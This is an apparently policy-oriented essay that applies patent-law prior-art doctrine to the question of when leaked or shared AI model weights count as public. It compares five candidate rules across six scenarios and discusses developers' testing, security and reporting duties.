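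American patent law can count something against a patent even when hardly anyone could have known about it. In *Egbert v. Lippmann* (1881), an inventor had given a friend a pair of corset springs, which she wore under her clothes for years. The Supreme Court called this a public use because he had placed no restriction on her, even though knowledge of it "may be confined to one person". The patent office usually keeps applications secret for eighteen months, and during that time an applicant can withdraw one to keep the information from becoming public. Once the office publishes an application, though, it counts as prior art from the day it was filed.

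Recall matters more for AI because copies of weights are hard to take back. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report, treats recall as depending partly on a model's size. Large, heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request has some chance of working, while a small model can run on a personal laptop. But several AI duties don't depend on recall. California's transparency report is due even for a chatbot that the developer can quickly switch off.

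Patent law's idea of a baseline fits AI regulation better. An inventor earns a patent only for something that goes beyond the prior art, and NTIA similarly wanted to judge future open models by the risk they add beyond that of models already in circulation. It warned, however, that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. To make that comparison, a regulator has to know which models people can already get, and the patent factors could help establish that.

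### Whether the factors are workable

Legal scholars have less confidence in the case law than the borrowing argument assumes. Hrdy and Sandeen (2021), in *The Trade Secrecy Standard for Patent Prior Art*, find no coherent theory in it of what makes something public. They contrast the corset, which counted as a public use, with an employee's invention that did not, even though he had shared it freely at work. In their view, many leading cases depend on whether the information was still a trade secret, whatever category the judges name.

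Thomas complains that courts accept as prior art sources so obscure that neither inventors nor patent examiners could realistically have found them. Companies accused of infringing a valuable patent do find them, because they can afford an exhaustive search. He would count something as prior art only if a skilled searcher could have located it with reasonable effort. Courts already word their test for printed publications in nearly the same way, so for those he objects to how generously they apply it.

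Despite these criticisms, the factors are useful because they cover the right evidence: how long a file was online, who could have found it and what the recipients had promised. A developer usually has much of this evidence in its logs and contracts. But competent judges can disagree about the same evidence, as they did in *SRI* over two folders on a server.

Such disputes are also slow. The patent tribunal ruled on Weber's manuals in 2022, and the appeal court reversed that ruling in 2024. Open models now trail closed ones by about three months, so they would have overtaken a leaked model long before the second ruling. A regulator could decide faster than a court, though it would have less evidence.

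### From a public invention to a dangerous file

Even if the factors worked perfectly, they might not be the right test for when weights are public. In a patent case, the court stops an inventor from charging for something the public already has, whereas many AI rules are meant to prevent harm. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), for example, recommends preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

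This difference affects which mistakes are tolerable. An inventor loses a patent if a court wrongly finds that a thesis was public, but if the court wrongly finds that it was not, people may pay for up to twenty years for something they already had. American courts guard against the first mistake by requiring clear and convincing evidence that a patent is invalid.

A cautious regulator would need different thresholds for finding that weights are public, depending on the duty at stake. It would set a high threshold for letting the developer stop guarding the weights, because a wrong finding there is dangerous. It could set a lower one for requiring the developer only to warn hospitals and power companies, since the same mistake would do little harm.

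Patent judges also decide in hindsight, whereas a developer needs to know its duties before it sends anyone a link. According to NTIA's *Recommendations*, another chapter of the 2024 report, it may be impossible to remove a capability from circulation once an open model has it. The agency used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a closed model first shows a capability and when an open model matches it. A test whose result comes after that period is of little use for prevention.

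A regulator could apply the patent factors in advance by asking what a planned transfer would make accessible. Patent lawyers do something similar when they tell a scientist to put a confidentiality notice on a poster. This works well enough for the planned transfer but less well for leaks, because the *Klopfenstein* factors cover what recipients should do with the material but not how likely they are to comply. *Cordis* is more helpful for leaks because the court considered whether companies like Shiley would have gained anything by releasing the paper.

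Patent law's diligent searcher is hypothetical, and what that person would have done with the document is irrelevant to the test. Safety depends on who actually obtains the weights and what they do with them. Suppose weights sit on an obscure server for two days, and the log records one complete download by someone who hid their address. Under *SRI*, the weights may well not be public. A regulator should still treat the download as an emergency, because that person could run the model and post it elsewhere within a day.

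The patent factors are good evidence about whether a stranger could have obtained a working copy, but a regulator still has to decide which duties should depend on that.

### Five possible rules

The narrowest rule would count weights as public only when the developer lets anyone download them. Castro is its clearest advocate. His phrase "freely accessible on the Internet" could also cover a stolen copy, but all his examples are developers' own releases. The definition in NTIA's final report is similar.

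A headcount test would treat weights as public once a fixed number of entities held them, such as NTIA's figure of 10,000. NTIA raised this only as a question, and none of the respondents discussed earlier took it up.

A patent-style accessibility rule would treat weights as public once an interested engineer could obtain a working copy with reasonable diligence. It would not count recipients bound by a real duty or custom of secrecy as the public. This rule is hypothetical and included for comparison, although GitHub's emphasis on discovery is close to it.

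Another constructed rule, based on the developer's control, would treat weights as public once the developer could no longer both identify every holder and bind each one not to pass them on. Hrdy and Sandeen support something like this for patents because they think trade-secret law is a surprisingly good way to separate public from secret information. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* mentions requiring firms that receive weights to have a licence, which would make the rule easier to apply.

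A regulator could also give up on a single definition and attach a separate threshold to each duty. In the version used for comparison here, the thresholds are:

| Duty or benefit | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Testing the model | Before any copy leaves the developer, except a copy for the testing itself |
| Guarding the weights | Until strangers can reliably get a working copy |
| Reporting to the authorities | When the developer learns of a copy that it did not authorise |
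| Relief for open release | Only if the developer has deliberately let anyone download the weights |

This rule is also constructed, but it resembles NTIA's recommendation that the government list specific risks and set leading indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each. NTIA's thresholds would measure how dangerous models have become, while those in the table measure how far a particular model has spread. A regulator could use both, and require testing only for models above some level of capability.

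The Abundance Institute (2024), a think tank, would probably reject all five rules. It wants the law to deter and redress concrete harms from the misuse of AI, whether the model is open or closed. SIIA also objects to sorting models in advance by whether their weights are available. Relying on laws against misuse is a sensible default for ordinary fraud, where the police may find the culprit and a court can compensate the victim. It works less well when an anonymous person abroad uses a leaked model to attack a hospital. It also doesn't settle what counts as publication, which already has legal consequences under American export law and the EU's AI Act.

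### The rules applied to six cases

Suppose that the same model is in each of these situations:

- An outside evaluator holds one copy under a signed secrecy agreement, and the developer audits it.
- A form has let in 300 academics, who hold identical copies and have accepted standard terms against sharing.
- Twenty cloud companies hold copies under negotiated contracts and rent out use of the model, but not the file.
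- Anyone can download the weights after ticking a box that promises not to share them.
- A thief posts a torrent on a forum that AI engineers read, and it works for six hours.
- One state steals the weights and keeps them secret.

The first four answer columns show whether the weights would count as public. The last column shows what the separate thresholds would require or allow.

| Case | Authorised public download | 10,000 holders | Patent-style accessibility | Holders not all known and bound | Separate thresholds |
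|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited evaluator | No | No | No | No | Keep guarding |
| 300 academics | No | No | Probably not | Not at first | Test beforehand; keep guarding |
| 20 cloud hosts | No | No | No | No | Test beforehand; keep guarding |
| Click-through download | Yes | From the 10,000th holder | Yes | Yes | Test beforehand; guarding ends; relief applies |
| Six-hour torrent | No | Unknown | Probably | Yes | Report; keep guarding for now; no relief |
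| Secret theft by one state | No | No | No | Yes | Report once discovered; keep guarding; no relief |

The evaluator and the click-through download are fairly easy, apart from the headcount's odd answer for an open download.

The case of the 300 academics is harder. Under a headcount test, their copies would be public if the threshold were 100 but not if it were 10,000. Under the patent-style rule, the secrecy terms and the selection of recipients keep the weights private, unless nearly everyone in the field who could use the model can get access through the form. Under the rule about control, the result depends on how the universities handle their copies. The developer has 300 names, but students who have never seen the terms may be able to access a copy on a shared cluster.

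If each academic independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 95 per cent. Testing the model before any academic receives it therefore seems more useful than deciding when the group is large enough to count as the public.

A duty to test should not wait until the weights are public. Twenty cloud hosts may serve a model to millions of customers, but none of the four single definitions covers those customers, because they receive no file. Hugging Face told NTIA that a controlled model can pose greater risks than open ones simply because so many people use it.

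In the six hours the torrent was up, an engineer with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could have downloaded the four original LLaMA models but not Llama 3.1 405B. With a connection ten times as fast, the engineer could have downloaded either. A judge applying the patent-style rule would have to decide which connection a diligent engineer has, which seems a poor basis for a legal duty. Anyone who finished the download could also restart the torrent the next week. With separate thresholds, the developer reports the leak at once and keeps guarding its own copies while it finds out whether other copies are still circulating.

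The rule about control gives its strangest result when a state secretly steals the weights, which then count as public although only one outsider has them and wants to keep it that way. It makes sense for that status to trigger a duty to report, but it would be absurd for it to end the duty to guard the weights. The developer may not know about the theft, so its duty to report can start only when it finds out, or perhaps when it should have noticed.

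With separate thresholds, developers would have to follow several triggers and could no longer simply say whether a model is public. SIIA warned NTIA about the risk of jurisdictions taking fundamentally different approaches, and that risk would grow if each country set its own thresholds. But developers already face much of this complexity because existing rules attach different consequences to similar words.

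### If a leak ended the developer's duties

A rule that ends duties after a leak makes security less valuable to the developer. Suppose a leak would cost the developer *L* in lost business, continuing its duties after the leak would cost it *D*, and better security would lower the probability of a leak by *r*. The better security is worth *r* × *L* to the developer if the duties continue after a leak, but only *r* × (*L* − *D*) if they end, because the leak would then save it *D*.

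Suppose *D* is $50 million and *r* is 4 percentage points. For a company that would lose $500 million from a leak, ending the duties lowers the value of the security from $20 million to $18 million, which would probably not change its plans. But for a company about to retire the model, which would lose only $60 million, the value falls from $2.4 million to $0.4 million. If *D* were larger than *L*, the company would be better off after a leak.

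*L* also leaves out the harm that a leak does to everyone else, so developers probably already spend too little on security. Ending their duties would increase that shortfall.

If strangers can download a model's weights, that is a good reason to end the developer's duty to guard them eventually, but the duty need not end automatically. The developer could ask a regulator to end it, and the regulator might agree once a working copy had been continuously available for, say, 30 days. Meanwhile, the developer could be required to spend about as much on helping defenders prepare as it would have spent on guarding the weights, so that the leak saved it little money.

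### If a leak brought the duties of open release

The opposite rule would treat the developer as if it had released the weights itself. This seems unfair to a company like NovelAI, whose weights were stolen in a break-in. The rule could also make secret thefts harder to discover, because the developer is often the only one who can report them and will hesitate if reporting brings expensive new duties.

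However, some developers whose weights leaked could have prevented it. The senators who wrote to Meta thought it should have expected LLaMA to spread. If every leak excused the developer from the duties of open release, a company could avoid those duties by sending weights to hundreds of people and waiting for one to post the file.

A regulator can deal with both problems by looking at the purpose of each duty. Defenders need to know what a leaked model can do, whoever posted it, so the developer should have to give them the model's test results. Requiring the developer to justify a release in advance makes no sense when the weights were stolen. The regulator can still fine the developer if its security was poor, so the penalty would depend on the developer's conduct rather than on a thief's decision to post the weights.

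### Testing before the first copy leaves

A victim can easily give defenders the test results if the tests are already complete. NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available, and that the results be public where possible. But a developer could send copies to 300 academics before the weights counted as widely available. The test should therefore come before any irrevocable transfer, meaning one after which the developer cannot confirm that every copy is gone.

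Anthony Barrett proposed a stricter sequence in a comment to NTIA, which quotes it in its discussion of staged release. Developers would first offer secured access to the model and release the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. On this view, a good test result is not enough, because some problems appear only when many people use the model.

Outside evaluators may need access before the tests are complete, so the rule needs an exception for them. The exception can be narrow, since many evaluators can work on the developer's own machines, and those who need a copy of the weights can accept audits.

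Some projects have no single moment of transfer. GitHub notes that EleutherAI let the public follow the training of its GPT-NeoX-20B model, and that the TinyLlama project posted intermediate versions during training. Castro adds that rules on developing and sharing models can be impractical for open-source projects, especially those without a central developer. Limiting the duty to highly capable models would spare most of these projects for now, because volunteers usually can't afford to train such models.

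A test before transfer does not help if someone steals the model before the developer has tested or shared it. An NTIA recommendation, made for another reason, would partly fill this gap. NTIA wanted the government to encourage, and where appropriate require, audits of closed models that are more capable than the best open ones, because such models indicate what open models will soon be able to do. After a theft, the authorities could learn from the same audits what the stolen model can do.

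### Relief only for deliberate publication

Exemptions for open release should go only to developers that publish their weights deliberately. Lawmakers grant these exemptions partly to encourage openness, and stolen weights usually circulate without a licence or documentation. Denying the exemption after a leak also removes one reason a developer might welcome a leak.

Thomas notes that prior art protects those who reasonably came to believe that an invention was free to use. People who download a leaked model in good faith, such as a student who fine-tunes one from a well-known site, deserve similar protection, at least until someone tells them that the model was stolen. Protecting them does not justify relieving the developer of its duties.

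A developer could also respond to a leak by officially publishing the same weights and claiming the exemption. If leaked copies are already widespread, the official release would add little risk, and it would give hospitals and other careful users a licensed copy. The developer should still have to pass the test first. If only a few people have the leaked file, the regulator should treat the official release like any other, because that release would make the weights widely available.
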